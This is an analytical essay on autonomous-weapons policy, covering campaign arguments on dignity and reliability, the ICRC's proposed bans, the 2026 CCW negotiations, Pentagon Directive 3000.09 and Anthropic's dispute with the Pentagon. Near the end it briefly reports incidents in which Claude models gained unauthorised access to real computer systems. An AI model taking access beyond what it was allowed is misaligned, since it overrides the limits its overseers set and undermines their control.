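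A government could also accept everything the campaigners said about civilians and still refuse a general ban. It could promise to use the weapons only in "kill boxes" marked out beforehand, or on the high seas, where civilians are few. This is a weakness in the argument for people who think a machine must not decide to kill, since these limits would still allow it to. People who care only about civilians should welcome the limits, provided armies keep to them.

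Rosert and Sauer proposed that campaigners lead with human dignity and demand that humans always make decisions about life and death. They would have kept the argument about civilians as a secondary one. Critics had called dignity vague. Rosert and Sauer replied that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and that the laws of war depend on all of them.

They expected three further objections:

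- **The proposal sets morality against law.** They answered that the two overlap but the moral question comes first. Campaigners usually brought morality into the legal debate through the Martens clause, which only started another legal dispute.
- **A dead man does not care what killed him.** They answered, like Heyns, that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, but put more weight on the society that sends the machine, which might lose touch with humanitarian norms if none of its members had to bear the burden of killing.
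- **The CCW deals with the laws of war, where dignity counts for little.** They answered that the debate did not have to stay in the CCW and probably would not, so campaigners needed an argument that would also work in the UN General Assembly and with the public.

Their forecast about the CCW has held up well, but their confidence that dignity would win public support seems less justified. They cited Carpenter's survey and a poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war, and they described the public's reaction as mostly visceral. In Rosendorf and colleagues' later experiment, however, most people chose the autonomous drone once they learned that it endangered fewer civilians. The dignity argument may be more durable than capability-based arguments even if it is not more popular.

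A capability-based argument that will fail in twenty years, once machines improve, may still persuade governments today. Its eventual failure matters less if campaigners can win a treaty first.

### How far the campaign followed the advice

Campaigners changed their demands more than their reasons. Two months after Rosert and Sauer's article appeared, Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. The briefing cited ethical considerations, but also growing concern about algorithmic bias, which is a worry about error.

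The coalition's website now lists "digital dehumanisation" among its main issues, which is close to Rosert and Sauer's complaint that a machine reduces its victim to a data point. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) described anti-personnel autonomous weapons as a "critical ethical and legal issue" that states had not addressed. It also warned, much as Rosert and Sauer had feared, that as the UN discussions concentrated on compliance with the law, the broader importance of meaningful human control "risks being downplayed". Yet the paper never uses the word "dignity", and it gives the protection of civilians as a reason for new law.

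A ban on targeting people would still remove one of their worries. Its wording makes no exception for accurate weapons, so an army could not exempt itself by building a more accurate one and could only argue that the ban had lost its purpose.

### The Red Cross's two prohibitions

The ICRC asks for the same ban, along with another. It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects users cannot adequately foresee, and autonomous weapons that target human beings. When its president presented these proposals in 2021, the ICRC gave different reasons for each. It wanted unpredictable weapons banned "notably because of their indiscriminate effects". It based the ban on weapons that target people on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and on the legal protection of civilians and of soldiers who can no longer fight.

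The first ban generalises the argument against landmines and would not cover a weapon whose effects its users understood. The second rests on both a capability-based and a legitimacy-based argument, so if either failed, it would still have the other to support it.

All other autonomous weapons would remain legal but restricted. The ICRC (2022) proposed limiting the duration, area and scale of their use, and confining them to targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. This would exclude a bus carrying troops, which may be carrying civilians later the same day.

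On 3 December 2026 the organisation's blog returned to the ban on targeting people. The title of the post, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), puts the ethical ground first. Governments had received a different emphasis in August, in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which gave three reasons for the ban:

1. It is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. They might hit civilians, or soldiers who were wounded, sick or surrendering.
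2. Police forces might acquire the weapons. Human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and the weapons would probably be incompatible with that.
3. States, armed groups, criminals or terrorists might obtain, modify and misuse them.

The first of these is capability-based and would not apply to a perfect machine. The second partly depends on whether a machine could recognise a last resort. The third is about the people who own the weapons. Greater accuracy might make this problem worse, because a weapon that reliably finds a chosen kind of person is useful to someone planning a massacre. The claim that a machine has no standing to kill is not among the three. The ICRC makes it elsewhere, arguing that only humans can understand the intrinsic value of a human life. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026)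 quotes an ICRC expert as saying that anti-personnel weapons reduce life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

In its dealings with governments, the ICRC did roughly the opposite of what Rosert and Sauer had recommended. It probably judged its audience correctly, since diplomats discussing the laws of war find legal arguments easier to answer than ethical ones.

The line it draws is also easier to defend on legal grounds. Its proposed clause would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", much as the landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine, as well as weapons with a target profile that otherwise represents people. A weapon that targets tanks would remain legal, although tanks have crews. If a soldier is wronged because no human considered whether he had to die, the driver inside the tank is wronged in the same way as the infantryman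 beside it. One can reply that the machine was looking for the vehicle and so did not reduce the driver to a profile, but this difference may not matter much to him. The distinction makes better sense as a precaution against error, because a sensor can recognise a tank more easily than it can recognise a man trying to surrender.

### What the September text lost

States first held expert meetings on autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014 and set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2023 the group tried to agree on the elements of an "instrument", "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty.

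The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted outside observers, so the parties had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The General Assembly decides by vote, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for one, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

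The experts' draft report of July 2026 included many of the restrictions that the capability-based argument supports. It prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required that weapons operate predictably and reliably, and that people be able to trace and explain what they did. Some of this wording had been removed and then restored. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints that it was missing from a text that states discussed in January. The draft did not ban targeting people. It also omitted a clause, still present in December 2025, that restricted the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

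The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. IANS also reports that Human Rights Watch listed further cuts.

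| Provision | Main reason for it | In the final report? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Machines make errors | No |
| Operation that people can explain and trace | People must find errors and answer for them | No |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | A person may catch errors, or ought to decide | No |
| Ethical considerations when using the weapons | Some uses may be wrong even if lawful | No |
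| Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war | Machines make errors | Yes |
| Control and human judgement | Depends on who is asking | Yes, as a means of complying with the law |
| Ban on targeting people | Errors and ethics | No, and the July draft did not have it either |

Neither government answered the Post's questions, so their reasons for the cuts are uncertain. Even a state that expects its weapons to be reliable might not want a treaty to require reliability, because other governments could then ask for test results, which armies do not like to publish. Some of the idea of predictability remained. The following week, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the measures for reducing risk still required that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting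 Parties*.

The most revealing change was from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer described both words. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to put "human" before each of them. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

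The reason given for the phrase may matter more than its word order. The report requires control and human judgement in order to ensure compliance with the law. If an army built a weapon that complied perfectly without them, it could argue that the requirement had served its purpose and no longer applied. The ICRC would disagree, because it reads the law as requiring humans to make the legal judgements themselves, but some states do not accept that the text says so. A UN transcript from the last day records Turkey's view that the words create no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war. Because the report no longer mentions ethics, a state that wants human control for its own sake has little in the text to cite.

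### What governments wanted, and why

Russia's position was the simplest. At the preparatory meeting it said that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that it had heard no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It added that the weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war. This is Arkin's argument, now made by a state, and it is an example of what Rosert and Sauer feared.

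The United States praised the September report and asked for more time, reasoning that both the technology and the way armies use it are changing quickly. It wanted experts to spend several years working out in more detail how existing rules apply, perhaps in specialised subgroups, while states voluntarily exchanged information about their own practice. By November it was openly arguing for voluntary norms rather than treaty prohibitions, JURIST reported.

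In a brief statement, China supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but gave no argument for or against any particular prohibition. India, which also wanted to continue deliberating, warned against stigmatising a technology that has peaceful uses.

European governments disagreed about how strongly to press for a treaty. Austria called for treaty negotiations because it feared that each country would otherwise interpret the law in its own way and thought another round of discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland also wanted a binding agreement but would have accepted one that mixed binding and non-binding parts. France said the next mandate could be for negotiation, but offered to work on whatever everyone could accept. Britain emphasised keeping the consensus and drawing on legal, military and technical expertise, and did not ask for a treaty.

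Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that supported a treaty. JURIST reported that most governments at the November conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

Almost all these reasons concern whether the law is adequate and how fast to proceed. Panama regretted the loss of the ethical considerations, and Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. But hardly anyone at the preparatory meeting argued that killing by machine is wrong in itself, so the objection that dignity counts for little in the CCW was fair.

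### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday the 21st. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority conceded the proposal in stages.

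By Thursday evening the important words were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". The new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and would add rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon states were looking at a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The proposal then became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements".

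At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow that allowed negotiations. By half past three both expressions were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draw it up, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

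The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Optimists can point out that the word "instrument" does not exclude a treaty. But Russia and the United States can each still block one in 2028, by which time armies will have had two more years to come to depend on the weapons.

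### Could any argument have survived the consensus rule?

Neither capability-based nor legitimacy-based arguments did well in 2026. The September cuts removed the wording on both reliability and ethics. In November, Russia fought hardest against the word "negotiate", which is not tied to either kind of argument.

Capability-based arguments have one advantage in talks that require consensus. All the parties accept that indiscriminate weapons are unlawful, so they can hardly reject a sentence that repeats this. Such a sentence stayed in the text because it asks for nothing new. Objections began when the text demanded something a government might find inconvenient, such as reliable operation or a person to review the targets.

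Supporters of a legitimacy-based argument have to ask for a new rule, which a state that considers existing law sufficient can refuse without defending the accuracy of its weapons. Still, the CCW's parties agreed to a ban of roughly this kind in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC (2026) cites this precedent along with landmines. People objected to what the lasers did to soldiers who were lawful targets, not to their accuracy. Concern for soldiers can therefore lead to consensus, but few armies relied on blinding lasers, and the ban still allowed rangefinders and other military lasers. Russia, by contrast, is using autonomous drones in its current war. Under a consensus rule, the strength of the argument may matter less than how badly the most reluctant state wants the weapon.

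The choice of argument would matter more if the majority acted without the objectors. Under Article 8 of the CCW, if a state proposes a new protocol and a majority of the parties agree, the UN has to convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots put the required number at 65, and by its count 66 parties had already accepted the experts' text, as it stood before the September cuts, as a basis for negotiation. But accepting a text as a basis for negotiation is easier than voting for a conference that Russia and the United States oppose. South Africa wants a treaty but warned against taking the issue outside the CCW, and Japan and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major military powers involved.

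The landmine and cluster munition treaties came about because willing states stopped waiting for the rest. A similar group could write a treaty that bans targeting people, which the CCW's 2026 drafts never did, and could give ethics as the reason. The treaty would not need Russia's approval, but it would not bind Russia either. It could restrain Russian drones only by making the weapons so disreputable that even states outside the treaty hesitated to use them. For that, campaigners would have to persuade people that using such a weapon is wrong even when it hits the right soldier.

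## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 of the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has governed American autonomous weapons since 2012. In early 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, insisted on keeping a stricter limit when dealing with the department, which then cancelled the company's contracts. Both the directive and Anthropic's limit depend mainly on how well machines perform. The government responded to Anthropic with a legitimacy argument about who may restrict an army rather than who may kill.

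### What the directive asks of a commander

The Pentagon's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, had the same wording, and an official quoted by the department called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the new text, noted that the phrase about human judgment was a central part of the American position at the UN.

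The directive does not define "appropriate", but its other provisions give some idea of what it means. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand it and switch it on and off. The armed forces must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it.

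None of this requires a person to approve each attack. The directive covers weapons that choose their own targets and sets out a procedure for approving such weapons. That procedure would be pointless if an operator had to approve every attack.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy some enemy tanks. If she picks out a particular formation and sends munitions that home in on it, the directive treats them as semi-autonomous. If she sends them to search a valley for two hours and attack any tank of a certain model, it treats them as autonomous, because a model of tank is a general class and not a specific group. Senior officials must have approved the weapon in advance, but nobody has to approve the attack on each tank. The commander exercises her judgement when she chooses the weapon, the valley and the time limit.

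Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider it again before the forces field it, together with the under secretary for acquisition, who replaces the one for research. Some weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles
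- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would include some kinds of jamming

In each of these cases, a human has picked the target or the target is an object. A weapon that finds and attacks soldiers on its own therefore needs the review, but the directive does not ban it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the directive does not cover mines.

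The main stated aim of these safeguards is to reduce failures that lead to attacks on unintended targets. This aim is capability-based, and the directive specifies that it means reducing such attacks to an acceptable level, not avoiding all risk by never firing. The requirement for human judgement could rest on either capability or legitimacy, but the directive gives no reason for it. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that human judgement was essential for obeying the laws of war, but complained that the revision left the old ambiguities in place. Under the directive, even a perfect machine would have to leave room for a commander's judgement, but no minimum is set, so officials who trusted the machine could decide that very little judgement was appropriate.

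### The revision that was due in September

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on a Washington Post investigation. The 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

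Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), hints at what may change. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It keeps commanders responsible for meeting their legal obligations. It criticises America's rivals for showing "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but never mentions human judgement over the use of force. The department could therefore satisfy the memorandum whether or not it keeps the sentence on human judgement that has stood since 2012. That sentence is the one to look for in a new text, because CNAS thought in 2023 that changing it would have been very significant.

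The annual review is to take account of the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", which makes sense for a rule about reliability. If a government thought people should make some decisions however good the machines were, improvements in the machines would give it no reason to reconsider the question every year.

The department is meanwhile preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it wants a new four-star command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027. More weapons may therefore depend on what the revised directive allows. The new command does not prove that the rules will loosen, however, because not all unmanned weapons choose their own targets.

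The memorandum also bars companies from keeping the ability to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to prevent its use. It requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, noted that many people saw this as a response to Anthropic.

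### From a contract clause to a blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Lin set out the undisputed facts, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those terms applied, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

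In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

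Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated his company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are less contradictory than he suggested, since an army that relies on a supplier it cannot control might want either to compel that supplier or to get rid of it. It is harder to see why an army that feared sabotage by a supplier would want to compel that supplier to provide more software.

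The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and commented, "I think we are very close here".

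The department denied wanting either use that Anthropic forbade. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). Read alongside the directive, his denial left room for weapons that choose their own targets, because an officer who sends a weapon to search a valley is involved. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare might have covered some of these weapons, so the two sides may still have disagreed.

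### Two refusals with different reasons

In his statement, Amodei refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. His reason was that today's frontier AI systems, the most advanced models, were "simply not reliable enough". He offered to work with the department on research to make these systems more reliable, but by his account it did not accept. He did not object to autonomous weapons as such. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

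That reason is capability-based. The offer to help improve the weapons' aim confirms this, because someone who thought machines had no standing to kill would not make it. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk", which is how a manufacturer talks about an unsafe product. It is unclear whether he meant only American civilians, but he did not mention the enemy soldiers whom the weapons would be meant to kill, and Heyns's objection was about those soldiers.

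Amodei gave a different reason for refusing mass domestic surveillance, which he called "incompatible with democratic values" and a risk to fundamental liberties. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, and he thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. Better models would not answer this objection, because a system that never confused two people with the same name would be fairer to both of them but would also make surveillance of everyone more effective.

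The perfect-machine question therefore applies differently to the two refusals that Anthropic presented together. If Claude never made an error, the company would lose its stated reason for withholding it from weapons, but not its stated reason for withholding it from surveillance.

The division is not exact. In the emails that Judge Lin described, Anthropic also worried about error, specifically that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Before discussing either use, Amodei wrote that AI can sometimes undermine democratic values and that some uses are also beyond what the technology can do reliably, but he did not say which reason applied to which use. In the paragraph on weapons, however, he mentions only reliability and oversight.

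Anthropic had a good reason to argue from reliability, because a company that trains a model knows a lot about how it fails and much less about when a nation should go to war or how it should fight. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding how the models behaved and were not "second-guessing" its expertise. This argument let Anthropic refuse without claiming to know better than the generals what was right. But it also made the refusal depend on test results, and the statement did not explain how good those results would have to be. A model might do better than an average soldier but worse than a soldier with good software, and Amodei did not say which comparison he meant.

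Anthropic could withhold only Claude, so its refusal could not keep the department from having autonomous weapons. Many of these weapons need no AI, and the drones in Ukraine use small recognition programs that run on cheap chips.

### The sentence about oversight

After his point about reliability, Amodei wrote that unless people properly oversee fully autonomous weapons, nobody can count on them to show the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". He introduced this with "In addition", as if it were a separate reason.

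Much of Amodei's complaint about judgement is again an argument about capability. A weapon that cannot be relied on to show judgement may perform badly, and a supervisor is there to catch its mistakes. This part of the complaint implicitly assumes that machines lack the judgement soldiers have, and Amodei did not claim that they always will. It would no longer apply if engineers built a weapon whose judgement matched that of the best troops.

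The guardrails are harder to classify because he did not describe them. They might be technical, such as a way for an operator to stop the weapon, or institutional, such as a law that limits its use, an officer who must answer for it, or an inspector who reads its records. A more accurate model would not create any of these. If he meant institutional guardrails, Anthropic could refuse even a perfect weapon until the institutions existed, but after that it would have no reason left to refuse. Such guardrails would govern how people deploy the weapon without requiring a human to decide on each death.

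A long essay that Amodei published in January offers more support for a lasting objection to autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons together and called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A ruler who wanted to turn an army on his own people would prefer accurate weapons, so perfecting them would not remove this fear. But the fear is about who controls the weapons, not whether a machine may kill an enemy soldier. Amodei did not use it in February to justify the refusal on weapons. If he had, Hegseth could have accused him even more plausibly of putting his own politics above the government's.

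### May a supplier set limits on a government?

Hegseth still made that accusation, writing that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Parnell had made the same point before the deadline: "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms".

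This is a serious legitimacy-based argument. It would hold even if Anthropic were right about Claude and the department wrong, because Americans can vote out a president who buys dangerous weapons but cannot vote out Amodei. Concluding that Anthropic should make military policy because it understands the model better would commit Estlund's expert/boss fallacy. But the argument gives no reason to keep a human in the decision to kill. An elected government could leave that decision to a machine, and on this argument no supplier would have the standing to stop it.

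Amodei conceded much of this. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was entitled to choose contractors who shared its vision. He promised to help it change suppliers smoothly. He claimed only that his company could decline to supply a product for two purposes. The disagreement is therefore about whether putting a condition in a contract is more like refusing to take part or giving the customer an order.

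Hegseth's own remarks are evidence that Anthropic's position was a refusal rather than a veto. He told the company that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's terms denied the military one company's software without denying it any kind of weapon.

The analogy weakens if only a handful of companies can make the best models. If all of them refused, voters could elect a government that promised autonomous weapons based on those models and not get them. A condition of sale also interferes more with the customer than a refusal to sell does, because it restricts how the customer uses the product. Thayer (2026) made this case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier who keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

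The most damaging evidence against Anthropic on this point is Michael's court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, its leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael was a party to the dispute, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If his account is accurate, though, the offer was a mistake. Under a fixed ban, commanders know beforehand what they can use the software for, but granting exceptions by phone during a crisis gives an unelected supplier a small share in command.

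The government's "any lawful use" standard gives elected lawmakers less control than it suggests, because they have set few limits of this kind. Where Congress has not legislated, the standard allows whatever the department's own policy allows, and the department can rewrite that policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, responded to the dispute by calling for Congress to enact binding rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved some by July. Someone who wants elected people to set the limits could object to both Anthropic's clause and Hegseth's.

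Democratic authority counts more heavily against Anthropic's refusal on surveillance than against its refusal on autonomous weapons. The weapons refusal rests on reliability, about which the company has knowledge that the government needs. The surveillance refusal would stand even if the technology worked perfectly, but Anthropic knows no more than other citizens about how much liberty to trade for security, and Amodei was in effect asking the department to obey a law that he thought Congress ought to pass. Conscience still supports him, because people do not usually need special expertise, or anyone's vote, to decline to help with something they believe is wrong.

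### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

| Law | Court | Ruling | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, on sabotage by an "adversary" | Federal district court in California | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | Designation set aside |
| Supply-chain security law of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two votes to one | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

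Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but ruled that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. Anthropic could not access or switch off a model that the Pentagon had already installed, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic.

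In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court later upheld it, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions. The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product in a way that denies its function, whatever their intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority also held that the department had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

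The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. They applied different laws, only one of which requires an adversary. The Californian judge looked mainly at models already in use, while the majority in Washington also considered future models. The Washington judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the Californian ruling under its narrower definition. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

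Neither court decided whether Claude was fit to control a weapon, but the question came up indirectly at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons for much the same reason. The judges treated the unpredictability as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it would be at least as good a reason to keep any such model from controlling weapons.

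In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress was concerned with deception and subversion, not with a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That risk matters for safety as well as business. Suppose a company finds that its model sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks. If it could lose all its defence work by raising the problem, it may keep quiet, and the department's tests may miss the fault.

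The supplier could respect the government's authority and still share what it knows by reporting every fault it finds and leaving the decision entirely to the department. This would satisfy a company that only wanted the government to know the risks, but the company would still object if it believed the government would go ahead and people would die because of the fault, since it would still be supplying the model.

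### What OpenAI accepted, and what Anthropic stood by

On the day the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order required any such contract to allow "any lawful use". The deal reportedly also included a "safety layer". In a memo to his employees that a news site later published, Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He had just lost the department's business to OpenAI, so his account alone is not enough to establish what the layer does.

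The two companies' terms can still be compared in principle. Anthropic's clause ruled out a use that the law allowed, but the company could enforce it only by going to court or ending the contract. A technical safeguard that blocked requests as they came in could be more effective than such a promise. But the June memorandum forbids suppliers from keeping the power to prevent use, so the safeguard would last only as long as the government wanted it. A contract that permits every lawful use restricts the department less whenever it loosens a policy that no statute requires.

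If models became accurate enough, the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions would shrink. OpenAI's terms would already permit a lawful autonomous weapon, and Anthropic would have to lift its ban or find another reason for it. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of retired senior officers.

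On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents did not involve weapons, but they support the claim that such models do not yet reliably stay within limits, which adds to the evidence for the argument Amodei had already made.

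## How a rule based on unreliability can collapse at once

Amodei kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, but he did not say what should happen once they become reliable. A hypothetical example shows how suddenly a rule based only on unreliability can fail.

### Sixteen errors, then eight, then four

Suppose a law requires a person to approve every attack for as long as machines misidentify targets more often than people do. People get 5 targets in every 100 wrong. The machine gets 16 wrong when parliament passes the law, 8 wrong a few years later, and 4 wrong a few years after that. If the person decides each case afresh, the law has these effects:

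| | Machine's errors per 100 | People's errors per 100 | Errors the law prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| First improvement | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Second improvement | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The first improvement is larger, but it leaves the law in force. The second removes the law's only justification, because keeping a person in charge now causes one more error per 100 attacks. Accountability and consent have not changed, since the officer cannot explain the machine's choices any better than before, and neither enemy soldiers nor voters have agreed to anything new.

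If only errors mattered, this would hardly be a collapse, because the law's benefit shrank steadily and near the crossing point it makes little difference to civilians who decides. But while the law was in force, it also ensured that a person could answer for each strike and could decide to hold fire. These benefits are worth as much at 4 errors as they were at 8, but they were never written into the law, so they disappear with it.

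People's error rate can change too. If training or better software cut it from 5 to 3, the law would apply again until the machine caught up. Heller, however, wrote in 2023 that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to critics, adds that the argument does not require machines to reach any fixed level of compliance.

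The date of the collapse also depends on the tests, so whoever chooses them has a large say in when the law ends. An error rate of 4 per cent is hard to tell from one of 5 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, testers would need about 6,700 cases for the machine and as many for people. In a test of 100 cases, luck could easily make the machine look better than people when it is worse, or worse when it is better.

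### Who has to prove what

When the machine's errors fall from 8 to 4, the burden of proof shifts from its supporters, who had to show that it was good enough, to the objectors, who now have to explain why anyone still needs a human.

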